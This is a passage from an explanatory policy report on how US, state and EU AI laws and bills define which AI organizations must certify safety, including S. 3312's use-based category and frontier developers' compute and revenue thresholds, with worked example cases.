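# Critical-impact AI organizations and certification of compliance: defining the category and enforcing the duty

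## What the terms mean and where they come from

A "critical-impact AI organization" is a legal category from S. 3312, a bill on artificial intelligence (AI) that six US senators introduced in November 2023. The bill would have required these organizations to certify to the Secretary of Commerce that their AI systems met federal testing standards, but Congress never passed it. Lawmakers in Congress, several US states and the European Union are still working out which companies should have to give the public some proof that their AI is safe, and what should count as proof.

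The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), as introduced, defines a critical-impact AI organization as any nongovernmental organization that is the deployer of a critical-impact AI system. A deployer is anyone who uses or operates an AI system, or offers it for others to use, except a mere end user. A critical-impact system is one used in biometric identification, critical infrastructure or criminal justice in a way that endangers safety or constitutional rights. An electric utility that uses AI software to run part of the grid could therefore fall into the category without having trained a model. The company that built the underlying model would stay outside it unless it operated such a system itself, although readers today will probably associate the phrase with companies that train the most powerful models, such as Anthropic,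 Google and OpenAI.

This matters to anyone who borrows the phrase for a new law, because most of the later laws and bills target the laboratories.

### The history of S. 3312

John Thune, a Republican from South Dakota, introduced the bill on 15 November 2023 with two fellow Republicans (Roger Wicker and Shelley Moore Capito) and three Democrats (Amy Klobuchar, John Hickenlooper and Ben Ray Luján). Governments had met in Britain two weeks earlier for the first AI Safety Summit. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out that OpenAI was openly arguing for the licensing of powerful models at the time. Thune and his cosponsors wanted something fairly mild by comparison, with companies vouching for their systems rather than waiting for permission to use them.

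The bill went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation and stayed there for eight months. On 31 July 2024, according to the legislation database LegiScan's entry *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*, the committee ordered the bill reported with "an amendment in the nature of a substitute", which meant sending it to the full Senate with a new text in place of the old one. Maria Cantwell, who chaired the committee, formally reported the substitute on 18 December 2024. Tammy Baldwin and Cynthia Lummis had joined as sponsors by then, which made four senators from each party. The print of that date, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act* (2024), shows the entire 2023 text struck out and the replacement in italics. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended sixteen days later without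 a vote by the full Senate.

Much of the 2023 text did not concern certification. Its first title covered research on marking where online content comes from and detecting AI output, as well as a study of how the federal government uses AI. The second title, on accountability, included a notice rule for websites that show AI-generated content and, more importantly, set out two tiers of regulated systems.

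The lower tier consisted of high-impact systems, which are developed specifically to make decisions about people's access to housing, employment, credit, education, healthcare or insurance, where that use poses a significant risk to rights or safety. The senators wanted transparency reports for these systems, and they wanted the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, to write sector-by-sector recommendations for federal agencies. The upper tier consisted of critical-impact systems, for which they wanted heavier requirements, namely a risk management assessment and certification against a standard for the testing, evaluation, validation and verification (TEVV) of AI systems.

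A bank that scored loan applicants with a risky enough AI system would have had to provide a report, and a company that ran a pipeline with one would have had to provide a certificate. A report describes what a company does, and it can be vague and still honest. But a government can punish a company for a false certificate, because it asserts that a particular system meets a particular standard, which is either true or false.

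### Designation, standard, certificate, audit, license

American car makers have certified their own products for more than half a century under the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966. Their example helps separate several ideas that are often confused in arguments about AI law.

Designation is how a company enters a regulated category. For cars it is automatic, so anyone who makes or imports vehicles for sale in the United States has the duties without being named by an official. Other laws require a decision about each company. For instance, a council of US financial regulators can vote to put a particular nonbank company under Federal Reserve supervision. S. 3312 took the same approach as the car rules. A deployer would have become a critical-impact AI organization as soon as it met the definition, whether or not the government knew.

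Compliance is measured against a standard. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) writes the federal motor vehicle safety standards, and a typical one sets a number and a way to measure it, such as the distance within which a car must stop from a given speed on a given surface. Two engineers who test the same car should get nearly the same result.

The certificate is the maker's formal statement that the car meets those standards. It appears on a label, usually on the frame of the driver's door. Lawyers call the arrangement self-certification because NHTSA does not approve the car before it goes on sale. The maker does not have to run NHTSA's own tests either. But the Vehicle Safety Act forbids a maker to issue the certificate if, using reasonable care, it would have reason to know that the certificate is false or misleading in a material way, so a maker that never checked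 cannot use its ignorance as a defense.

In an audit, an outside party checks whether a company does what a standard, or its own published plan, requires. The Vehicle Safety Act does not provide for private auditors. Instead, once cars are on sale, NHTSA buys a sample from dealers, as a customer would, and tests them itself. If a car fails, the agency can force a recall.

A license is permission that a company must have before it acts. European car makers need something similar, called type approval, from an authority before they can sell a model. The US Federal Aviation Administration issues a "type certificate" for each aircraft design, which despite its name is a government approval, much closer to a license than to the manufacturer's own certification label on a car door. Because the word "certification" in an AI bill's heading can mislead in the same way, it is worth checking who signs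 the document and whether the product can be sold without it.

Self-certification is quick, and it makes the company solely responsible for being right. It has worked tolerably for cars because the standards are testable and NHTSA can buy the cars from a dealer. Neither condition is guaranteed for AI. When Thune introduced S. 3312, the federal TEVV standards that companies would certify against did not exist, and an outsider cannot buy a copy of the software that runs a power grid.

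### The law in December 2026

Since 2023 lawmakers have mostly turned to another instrument, the frontier AI framework, which is a developer's own written plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. The law requires the developer to publish the plan and usually to follow it. CSIS sees an emerging consensus around such frameworks, at a time when the federal government has been opposing state attempts to regulate frontier AI. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more computing power than a legal threshold, often 10^26 operations. The heaviest duties fall on large frontier developers, which also meet a size threshold.

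Three states have enacted laws of this kind. The American Enterprise Institute, another Washington think tank, groups them in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) by their common parts: transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It is the only one of the three with a record of enforcement choices to study. In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, Ziosi (2026) expects those choices to matter well outside California.

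New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. In November 2026, the trade publication The Paypers reported in *New York RAISE Act* that the state had opened registration for the developers the act covers.

Illinois enacted SB 315 in July 2026, and it too takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026), calls it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. The audits begin in 2028.

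The EU AI Act has been in force since August 2024, and its duties start in stages. It has two halves because the original draft regulated AI systems by what people use them for, and then, as CSIS recounts, the EU scrambled to modify it to deal with generative models. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and The Next Web reported a year later that the European Commission could now evaluate those models and restrict their access to the market. The duties for "high-risk" systems start later, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them further.

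Congress has three main bills on frontier AI. None is law, and one exists in two versions that differ on a basic point.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The bill is numbered H.R. 9925 (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It came out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have blocked state laws on AI model development for three years, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The July bill kept a narrower form of this preemption (the displacement of state law by federal law). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section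 Summary FRONTIER Act* lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the state laws targeted. States could still have regulated deployers and users, but they could not have imposed new duties of their own on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside verification or incident reporting.

By 20 November Trahan had released a revised version that sets a federal floor, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) in *Policy can still work on short timelines*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer. States could then go further than Congress. The revision also adds a category of catastrophic risk from AI that can train its own more powerful successor. A company planning its compliance could have expected one national rulebook under the July text, but under the November text it should expect the state laws to stay.

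The MONITOR Act, the licensing bill, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, announced it on 3 December 2026 in a news release carried by Targeted News Service. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) remark that the bill would in effect formalize what the Trump administration already does. An executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary framework for early government access to top models and disclaimed any licensing requirement. In the same month, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. An October analysis in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, calls the administration's approach a de facto licensing system.

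The SAFE AI Act is the least settled of the three. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican from Utah, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). They published the full text on 2 December. Beyer's release, also on Targeted News Service, calls it a discussion draft, meaning that the sponsors want comments before they introduce a bill. They propose mandatory safety frameworks, incident reporting, an outside check on the companies' work and emergency power to stop a dangerous model. Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states.

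According to Hashim and colleagues, the SAFE AI draft, MONITOR and the revised FRONTIER Act would each create a new regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced AI, and would each give the government power to block dangerous models. None would preempt stronger state laws. Separately, a White House body called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

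The table sorts these instruments, and S. 3312, by the main thing a company must produce or obtain.

| Law or bill | Main thing the company must produce or obtain | What that is |
|---|---|---|
| S. 3312 (lapsed) | Statement to the Secretary of Commerce that a critical-impact system meets TEVV standards | Certificate |
| California SB 53 | Its own framework, made public, and incident reports | Published framework |
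| New York RAISE Act | Its own framework, made public, and incident reports | Published framework |
| Illinois SB 315 | Published framework and, from 2028, a yearly outside check | Framework plus audit |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Signed declaration that the system meets the Act's requirements | Certificate |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Technical documentation, under Commission supervision | Documentation |
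| FRONTIER Act, July | Published framework, yearly audit and, for the very largest developers, continuing outside assessment | Framework plus audit |
| FRONTIER Act, November | Cooperation with federal evaluations | Government evaluation |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | License |
| SAFE AI Act draft | Safety framework, incident reports and evaluations | Framework plus government evaluation |

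Some of these entries need qualification. California's law forbids a large frontier developer to make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance with its own framework, which gives a public statement some of the legal force of a certificate. But the developer writes the framework itself, so its compliance isn't measured against an outside standard. Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Department would license not developers but independent verification organizations (IVOs), private bodies that assess the very largest developers. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend a model on finding an imminent catastrophic risk, but this isn't licensing, because a developer wouldn't need the Secretary's approval to go ahead.

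That leaves the EU's rules for high-risk systems as the closest existing counterpart to S. 3312. The provider draws up a declaration of conformity, signs it and keeps it ready for national authorities. For many kinds of system, the provider bases this declaration on its own internal checks, much as a car maker does in the United States. The EU's list of high-risk uses also overlaps heavily with the two American tiers, including biometrics, critical infrastructure, credit and hiring. But the EU defines a provider as the company that develops the system or puts its name on it. S. 3312 would have required the signature from the organization that deploys the system, which no other law or bill in the table does.

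## Defining the category by what the AI system is used for

An organization that ran an AI system in a sensitive setting would have had to use the definitions in section 201 to determine for itself whether S. 3312 required it to certify compliance. A Senate committee rewrote much of that section between the U.S. Senate's 2023 text and its 2024 substitute. Some of the edits only tidy the wording, but others add whole industries to the category or remove them from it.

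### The section 201 test, in 2023 and in 2024

The organization must be a nongovernmental deployer, though neither version defines "nongovernmental." A police department that runs its own software is therefore outside the category. A city water department presumably is too, even though most Americans drink water from publicly owned systems. A private company that does the same job with the same software may be in the category.

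The definition excludes any system that serves solely the Department of Defense or an intelligence agency. A product that a contractor sells to both the Army and a pipeline company therefore stays in the category.

The next element is the field of use, which must be biometric identification, critical infrastructure or criminal justice. The 2023 definition required a system to make decisions with a "legal or similarly significant effect" on one of these fields. European data protection law uses nearly the same phrase for decisions about people, such as refusing someone a loan. The phrase fits machinery badly, since opening a valve, for example, has no obvious legal effect. The definition also arguably leaves out software that only advises, because a human still makes the decision.

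The 2024 text covers systems that make decisions and those that would "substantially replace or facilitate" discretionary human decisions. "Facilitate" is broad enough to include an alert on a control-room screen, which helps the operator decide what to do next, and it might include a demand forecast. A company could no longer escape the category by having a person give final approval. For the lower tier of high-impact systems, which covers matters such as credit and housing, the committee wrote only "substantially replace."

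The committee also revised each of the three fields. For biometrics, the 2023 text covered the collection of data without a person's consent, and the 2024 text also covers analysis. That is an improvement because face matching mostly analyzes existing pictures.

The 2023 text took its definition of critical infrastructure from the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001: systems and assets so vital that their loss would have a debilitating effect on national security, the economy or public health and safety. It added space-based infrastructure. Each company would have judged for itself whether its infrastructure was that vital. Under the 2024 text, infrastructure counts only if the Secretary of Homeland Security has determined that it is critical and it belongs to one of six kinds: transportation, energy, electrical, communications, manufacturing, or the supply and production of "water and hazardous materials".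 This excludes hospitals, payment systems and the food supply, although the federal government includes all of them among its critical sectors. It also excludes space infrastructure, except perhaps satellites that Homeland Security treats as communications infrastructure.

Read literally, the last of the six kinds covers only infrastructure that handles both water and hazardous materials. A court would probably read "and" as "or", but a drafter shouldn't rely on that. A more serious problem is that the bill doesn't say whether Homeland Security decides sector by sector or plant by plant. A decision about the whole water sector would bring in a private company that serves one village, while a list of named plants might leave out nearly every company. Companies would still have entered the category automatically, but only after an official had made a decision covering the infrastructure they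 run.

The 2024 text's criminal justice heading covers only actions by a government or its contractors. Both versions rely on a federal definition that includes crime prevention, so the 2023 wording could have covered a shop that used AI to spot thieves. A shop that identified customers by their faces would still have to consider the biometrics heading.

The last part of the test is risk, where the committee's edits matter most. The 2023 text defined significant risk as "a combination of severe, high-intensity, high-probability, and long-duration risk" to people, so all four qualities had to be present. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, pointed out in its *FLI Recommendations for the AI Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2024) that this would exclude risks such as a failure in the software that manages critical infrastructure,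 which may be unlikely but catastrophic. The institute proposed deleting "a combination of" and changing the final "and" to "or".

The committee's substitute came close to that by redefining significant risk as the risk of "high-impact, severe, high-intensity, or long-duration harm", or a high probability of substantial harm. Severe harm now needs no minimum probability. Any controller in a chemical plant carries some risk of severe harm, however small, so almost everybody in the field might now meet a test that almost nobody would have met before. A judge might restore a minimum probability, on the ground that a one-in-a-billion risk isn't "significant" in the ordinary sense, but the definition doesn't include one.

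For rights, the committee moved in the opposite direction. In 2023 a significant risk to constitutional rights was enough, but in 2024 the system's use must actually violate those rights. A company would therefore not know that it owed a certificate until it concluded that its product was helping to violate the Constitution. With few exceptions, the Constitution also restrains only governments, so this branch of the test would apply mostly to firms working for a government. Other firms would generally have to be covered by the safety branch.

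The institute raised another objection, which the committee did not take up. The bill's risk assessment is meant to determine how dangerous a system is, but a company has to do one only if its system is already dangerous enough, so a company that sincerely believes its system is safe never has to check. The institute wanted the law to presume that any system in the three fields poses a significant risk, and to use the assessment to establish how much. The argument is sound. The looser 2024 wording reduces the problem for safety, but the committee made it worse for rights.

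### Four cases

The table applies both versions to four organizations. It assumes that the water company and the grid operator are private.

| Case | 2023 text | 2024 text |
|---|---|---|
| Water company whose AI sets pump speeds | Probably out, because a severe failure is unlikely | In, if Homeland Security has determined that the waterworks are critical |
| Vendor that runs face matching for the police | Doubtful | Probably in if a false match counts as a risk to safety, otherwise only if the use violates rights |
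| Bank with an AI credit model | Out, but may owe a high-impact report | Out, and probably owes no report if it obeys lending law |
| AI lab whose chatbot a grid operator adopts | Both probably out while the chatbot only advises | The operator, the lab or both may be in |

Pump control is the easiest case to place in a field, because software that sets the pressure in water mains directly manages the waterworks. If the pressure falls too far, contaminated groundwater can seep into the pipes and make people ill. But a competent utility designs its system to make this rare, so under the 2023 text it would have fallen outside the category. The text would have required certification only from companies that expected their software to cause frequent, severe and lasting harm, and those companies should not be running it.

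Whether a face-matching vendor is a deployer depends on who operates the software. Suppose the vendor hosts it, and detectives upload a picture from a crime scene and get back a list of possible matches. The vendor is operating a system for use by a third party, so it is a deployer. Under the 2023 text, it could argue that the software makes no decision, since a detective chooses whom to pursue. The word "facilitate" in the 2024 text rules out that argument. The vendor's remaining defense would be about risk. A false match can put an innocent person in jail, which is a severe harm, but a lawyer could dispute whether it is a harm to "safety". Whether a particular arrest violated the Constitution also depends on what else the police knew.

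If the vendor instead sells a finished program that the police install on their own servers, the operator is a government body, and there may be no critical-impact AI organization. The 2024 text narrows this gap by also treating an entity as a deployer if it substantially modifies a system, or trains it on new data, for someone else to use. A vendor that retrained a purchased model on a department's mugshots would therefore be covered.

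The bank is outside the top tier under both versions because credit isn't one of the three fields, but it might fall into the lower, high-impact tier. DLA Piper's *US senators introduce bill to establish AI governance framework* (2023) judged that the high-impact reports could have the largest effect of anything in the bill, since there are far more high-impact systems than critical-impact ones. That judgment was about the 2023 text, which covered systems "specifically developed" to make decisions on matters such as credit. The 2024 text says "specifically deployed", so a bank could no longer avoid the duty by adapting a general model. But the new risk wording also applies to this tier. Refusing someone a loan rarely endangers safety, which leaves only models whose use violates rights under the Constitution or federal law. The 2024 text would also have treated a bank as compliant if it already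 managed its risks under applicable rules or guidance from a federal regulator.

### Developers, deployers and a chatbot in the control room

Nothing in section 201 depends on a model's size or capability, and there is no threshold for computing power or revenue like those in later laws. A lab could spend a billion dollars training a model and remain outside the category, because training isn't deploying a system in one of the three fields. Releasing the model as a homework helper would be deployment, but still not in any of those fields.

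Under the bill, the lab at that first stage is a developer, an entity that initially designs, codes, produces or owns a system that others will build on. A developer that agrees to supply a critical-impact deployer must provide the information the deployer reasonably needs for its risk assessment, though the clause on fines names only deployers. This information includes an overview of the training data, the model's size and architecture, and a list of permitted, restricted and prohibited uses. In 2023 the bill also required developers to disclose the model's known capabilities, limitations and risks, and in 2024 the committee extended this to reasonably foreseeable ones.

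Now suppose the grid operator adopts the lab's chatbot to advise control-room staff on how to route power around a damaged line. If the operator downloads the model and runs it on its own machines, the operator is the deployer and the lab remains a developer. The case is harder if the lab hosts the chatbot and the operator uses it over the internet, because the lab is then operating a system for a third party that uses it to manage the grid. The definition covers a system that is "used or intended to be used" in this way, and does not specify whether the deployer must know about the use. Read literally, it could make the lab a critical-impact AI organization as soon as a customer chose to use the chatbot this way.

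The lab could reasonably argue that the relevant "system" is the operator's own tool, made up of the chatbot, the grid data and the operator's instructions, and that the lab runs only one component. A ban on such uses in the lab's terms of service would help show that it didn't intend them, but wouldn't show that they didn't happen.

Whether the operator is also covered depends on the definition of an end user, which the committee added in 2024. An end user is an entity that obtains a system from a deployer, doesn't substantially modify it, and can rely on a report or assessment that the deployer files for the system. The grid operator is therefore not covered if the lab files an assessment, but is itself a deployer if the lab files nothing. The definition is useful because it ensures that somebody always holds the duty. But each company would prefer the other to file, and an operator might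 not know whether it is covered until it learns what its supplier has filed.

Section 209, also new in 2024, requires an entity that is "a deployer and a developer" to meet the requirements for both. A lab that built a model, used it to run a private power plant and supplied it to other plants would therefore have to certify its own system and give its customers the information required of a developer. Under the 2023 definition, a developer "does not act as a deployer" of the same system, so a lab could have avoided its developer duties by deploying the system itself. The Future of Life Institute had asked the senators to strike that exclusion. The committee added section 209 but kept the exclusion, so under the definitions no entity can be both deployer and developer of one system. A court would probably give section 209 some effect and apply both sets of duties, but a lab's lawyers could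 argue that it covers only firms that develop one system and deploy another.

Section 209 doesn't bring in a lab merely because it develops a model. The lab must first be a deployer.

### Should the law follow the use or the model?

The main argument for a use-based category is that the danger depends on what the software is connected to. The same model can write a poem or open a sluice gate, and only the deployer knows how far the gate opens, who is downstream and whether a person can close it by hand. The deployer can test for those things, which a lab with a million customers can't do. A use-based category also spares research the burden, because a university that trains a model and publishes its findings hasn't deployed it in a facility such as a power station. And a list of uses goes out of date more slowly than a computing-power threshold, because water systems will still matter as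 models grow.

The Future of Life Institute acknowledged that the senators preferred this approach, but argued that it doesn't suit general-purpose AI, because such systems can have abilities nobody trained them for and customers will use them in ways nobody planned. Once a system is in a control room, the institute argued, it is too late to examine it before use. It wanted the critical-impact category to include developers, because they are best placed to find and fix problems early, and any general-purpose system more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the start of 2024. Models that run on a single desktop computer have since surpassed GPT-4, so the rule would now cover a very large number of systems, many of them harmless.

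The bill partly answers this objection by covering actual as well as intended uses, so an unplanned use in the power grid triggers the duties for the organization that made the connection. Adding every strong general-purpose model to the same category would also produce odd certificates, because a lab would have little to certify about a pump it has never seen.

The reply fails for harm that doesn't pass through a listed deployer. Someone who uses a chatbot to help design a pathogen or break into a network isn't managing infrastructure and won't submit a risk assessment to the Commerce Department. No list of sensitive uses can address this, because the danger comes from the user, and only the company that trained or hosts the model can act beforehand. The institute was therefore right that the bill had a gap, but a separate set of duties for developers would fill it better than a wider definition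 of "critical-impact". The senators may have considered something similar. The 2023 text mentions a "critical-impact foundation model" once, in its list of what an assessment must describe, without defining it. The 2024 text drops the phrase.

The EU did choose separate duties, and it regulates general-purpose models, as the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) puts it, according to their capabilities.

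### The European list and the Colorado law

The EU's high-risk list covers all four cases above, though on different terms. It puts credit scoring in the same tier as critical infrastructure, so a European bank has heavy duties that an American one would have avoided. It also includes face matching after the fact, as a form of remote biometric identification. Statewatch's *Annex I*, which reproduces the list, shows an exception for systems that only confirm that people are who they say they are, such as a phone that unlocks for its owner's face. Live face recognition by the police in public places is mostly illegal.

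For infrastructure, the EU's high-risk category is narrower than the 2024 text of S. 3312 because it covers only "safety components". The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page classifies an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water system as high-risk, but not an assistant that predicts electricity consumption or a tool that warns a grid control center of a coming outage so that staff can switch loads. The Commission excludes the warning tool because it "only enriches the decision-making options" of control center staff. S. 3312 would probably cover that tool, since enriching someone's options is a good description of facilitating a decision.

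Even with the Commission's examples, the line between high-risk systems and others is hard to follow, because a single product could fit examples on both sides. The Commission counts a system that detects anomalies in grid data as high-risk if it does so to support decisions about load or shutdown, but not if it does so for a human operator to check.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) take a position on chatbots close to what the Future of Life Institute wanted. If a company presents its system as suitable for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's intended purpose, and the system as high-risk. Forbidding those uses in the terms of service isn't enough if the company's marketing promotes them. A grid operator that put an office chatbot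 to a high-risk use would take on the provider's duties, because it would have changed the system's purpose. The guidelines are a draft and won't be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively.

None of these high-risk duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The rules for the listed uses now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery, start on 2 August 2028.

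Colorado's 2024 law regulated "high-risk" AI systems and put duties on both developers and deployers to prevent discrimination, but the state replaced it before it took effect. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a substitute that drops the high-risk category and regulates "automated decision-making technology", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). PYMNTS's *Colorado Refines, Rather Than Retreats From, AI Regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from the technology toward its real-world outcomes. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers a tool if a business uses it to "materially influence a consequential decision" about someone's access to, for example, a job or a place at a school. This definition corresponds to the lower tier of S. 3312 and does not extend to infrastructure such as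 pumps and power lines.

The new law starts on 1 January 2027, unless a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI delays it. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave that date on 20 November. The state's attorney general published interim draft rules in October and promised to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, complains in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) that the promise doesn't bind future enforcement. It also asks the state to narrow a presumption about when a tool has material influence. S. 3312 would have led to the same dispute over "facilitate", because many businesses keep a person in the process and would like that person to count.

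### Who decides what "significant risk" means

Colorado's attorney general can at least write rules about the state's vague terms. Under S. 3312, the Secretary of Commerce could write testing standards, set the format of reports and grade the fines, but neither version of the bill let the Secretary define "significant risk". That might not have mattered much until 2024, because under *Chevron*, a 1984 Supreme Court decision, judges accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous law.

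The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* on 28 June 2024 in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*. Judges must now decide for themselves what a law means. They may give weight to an agency's reading, especially where it rests on expertise, but they don't have to accept it merely because it is reasonable. The Senate committee voted on its substitute five weeks later without closing the gap.

If a water company decided that the risk from its pump software wasn't significant and didn't submit a certificate, the Commerce Department could disagree and fine it. If the company went to court, a judge would interpret "severe" and "high-impact" independently, and a judge in another state might interpret them differently. Other water companies would have to wait for an appeal to learn whether they were in the category. The department couldn't settle the question through its testing standards either. A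 standard could exempt some systems in practice by not applying to them, but it couldn't add a system that the statute leaves out.

In *Loper Bright*, the Court recognized that Congress can expressly give an agency the power to define a term, and a judge then checks only that the agency stayed within that power and reasoned properly. The 2024 text does roughly this for infrastructure by having the Secretary of Homeland Security determine what is critical. Congress could do the same for risk in one sentence, such as "as the Secretary of Commerce may further define by regulation". Europe's legislators went further and let the Commission add new uses to the high-risk list, within limits, whereas adding hospitals under S. 3312 would have taken an act of Congress.

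## Defining the category by the developer's scale, and deciding who is in it

The frontier laws regulate the company that trains a model, regardless of how its customers use it. Ideally they would cover every developer whose models could cause a catastrophe, and no others. Nobody can measure that risk directly, especially before the model exists, so lawmakers use proxies that they hope track it. American laws and bills use the computing power that goes into training, together with the company's revenue and sometimes its spending on AI. The EU also starts from computing power, but its officials can judge a model by its capabilities as well.

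### What each test stands in for

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. For a language model, engineers estimate it as six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations. A model with ten times as many parameters and the same data takes about 9 × 10^25. The developer knows this figure before training starts, because it has to plan for computing that costs tens of millions of dollars. Compute serves as a proxy for capability because larger training runs have generally produced more capable models.

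Revenue mostly indicates whether a company can pay for lawyers, safety staff and auditors. It says little about danger, since a company can earn billions from a harmless product. Spending on AI is more relevant because it includes researchers, experiments and failed runs as well as a model's final training. Some lawmakers measure reach by counting users. The child-safety provisions of the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), a bill from January, cover a chatbot only if it has at least a million monthly users.

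Lawmakers ultimately care about capability, but someone has to test for it once the model exists, and the result depends on how hard the tester tries. A company has a reason not to try hard if a high score would bring it under regulation. An official who can weigh all of these factors should make fewer absurd decisions than a formula would produce, but will take longer and will have to defend those decisions in court.

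### The thresholds

| Law or bill | Training compute | Size of the company |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act, large frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | Over $500 million revenue in the previous calendar year |
| FRONTIER Act (July), large | More than 10^26 | Over $50 million revenue and at least $1 billion AI spending, over 36 months |
| FRONTIER Act (July), very large | More than 10^26 | Over $5 billion revenue and at least $10 billion AI spending, over 36 months |
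| EU AI Act, systemic risk | More than 10^25, as a presumption | No test |

The American texts call a company that passes only the compute threshold a "frontier developer" and give it lighter duties. They all count a company's revenue together with that of its affiliates, which are companies that control it, that it controls, or that share an owner with it. Illinois's SB 315 appears to use the same compute and revenue thresholds as California and New York, but a company near either threshold should check the figures in the signed act.

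New York's definitions come from the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, an amending bill that replaced the original text. The bill counts the compute used for any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning as well as for the first training run. It also exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state when they do academic research on AI. This exemption may matter more than expected, because a large university with a hospital easily takes in $500 million a year, and without the exemption only the compute threshold would keep it out of the upper tier.

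The Great American AI Act, the June draft behind the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), set the threshold for large developers at $500 million in revenue for the previous year, the same as the states, according to the news site ArcaMax. By July the sponsors had added the spending test and cut the revenue threshold to $50 million over three years, which is about $17 million a year, or roughly a thirtieth of what the states require.

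The July figures may change. Targeted News Service reports that Trahan released a summary of her revision on 19 November and promised the full text later, so a company near one of these thresholds has reason to check whether the revision changes it. Hashim and colleagues report that Obernolte is not formally on the revised bill. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the July bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

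The EU's AI Act uses its compute threshold differently, as a presumption. Under Article 51, a general-purpose model carries "systemic risk" if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The European Commission can still designate a model below that threshold, using the criteria in Annex XIII: its parameters, data, training compute, kinds of input and output, benchmark results and users. The annex presumes that a model has a wide reach once it is available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

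### Four developers

Suppose that four companies offer general-purpose models in California, New York and the EU.

The startup has raised $6 billion and spent $4 billion of it on AI in three years, half of that in the last year. It has trained one model with 3 × 10^26 operations. A few early customers have paid it $20 million in all.

The giant earns $300 billion a year, spends tens of billions on AI and has trained a model with 10^27 operations.

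The tuner earns $700 million a year and has spent $400 million on AI in three years. It takes a model that another company trained with 4 × 10^26 operations and published for anyone to download, then trains it further with 10^24 operations.

The distiller earns $900 million a year and has spent $1.5 billion on AI over three years, including $600 million in the last year. It used only 5 × 10^25 operations to train a compact model on the answers of a stronger one, a method called distillation. The compact model matches the leading models on many tasks.

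| Developer | California and New York | FRONTIER Act, July | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup | Frontier developer, but not large | Frontier developer, but not large unless interest counts as revenue | In, by presumption |
| Giant | Large | Very large | In, by presumption |
| Tuner | Probably out | Doubtful, and in the lowest tier at most | Out; the original developer is in |
| Distiller | Out | Out | In, by presumption |

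The startup avoids the heavier American duties because it hardly sells anything. Under the June draft, a rich lab with no revenue could train frontier models and have no duties under the bill. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an online commentary on the July bill, welcomes the spending test as the solution, but it is only a partial one because the July text requires revenue as well as spending. If the revenue test is meant to exempt companies that can't afford to comply, a company that has spent $4 billion doesn't need the exemption. The July text also leaves "gross revenues" undefined. The startup's unspent $2 billion would earn about $80 million a year in government bonds at 4 percent, enough to pass the $50 million line within eight months. Accountants wouldn't normally count that interest as revenue for a software company, but tax lawyers do count interest in "gross receipts", a very similar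 phrase.

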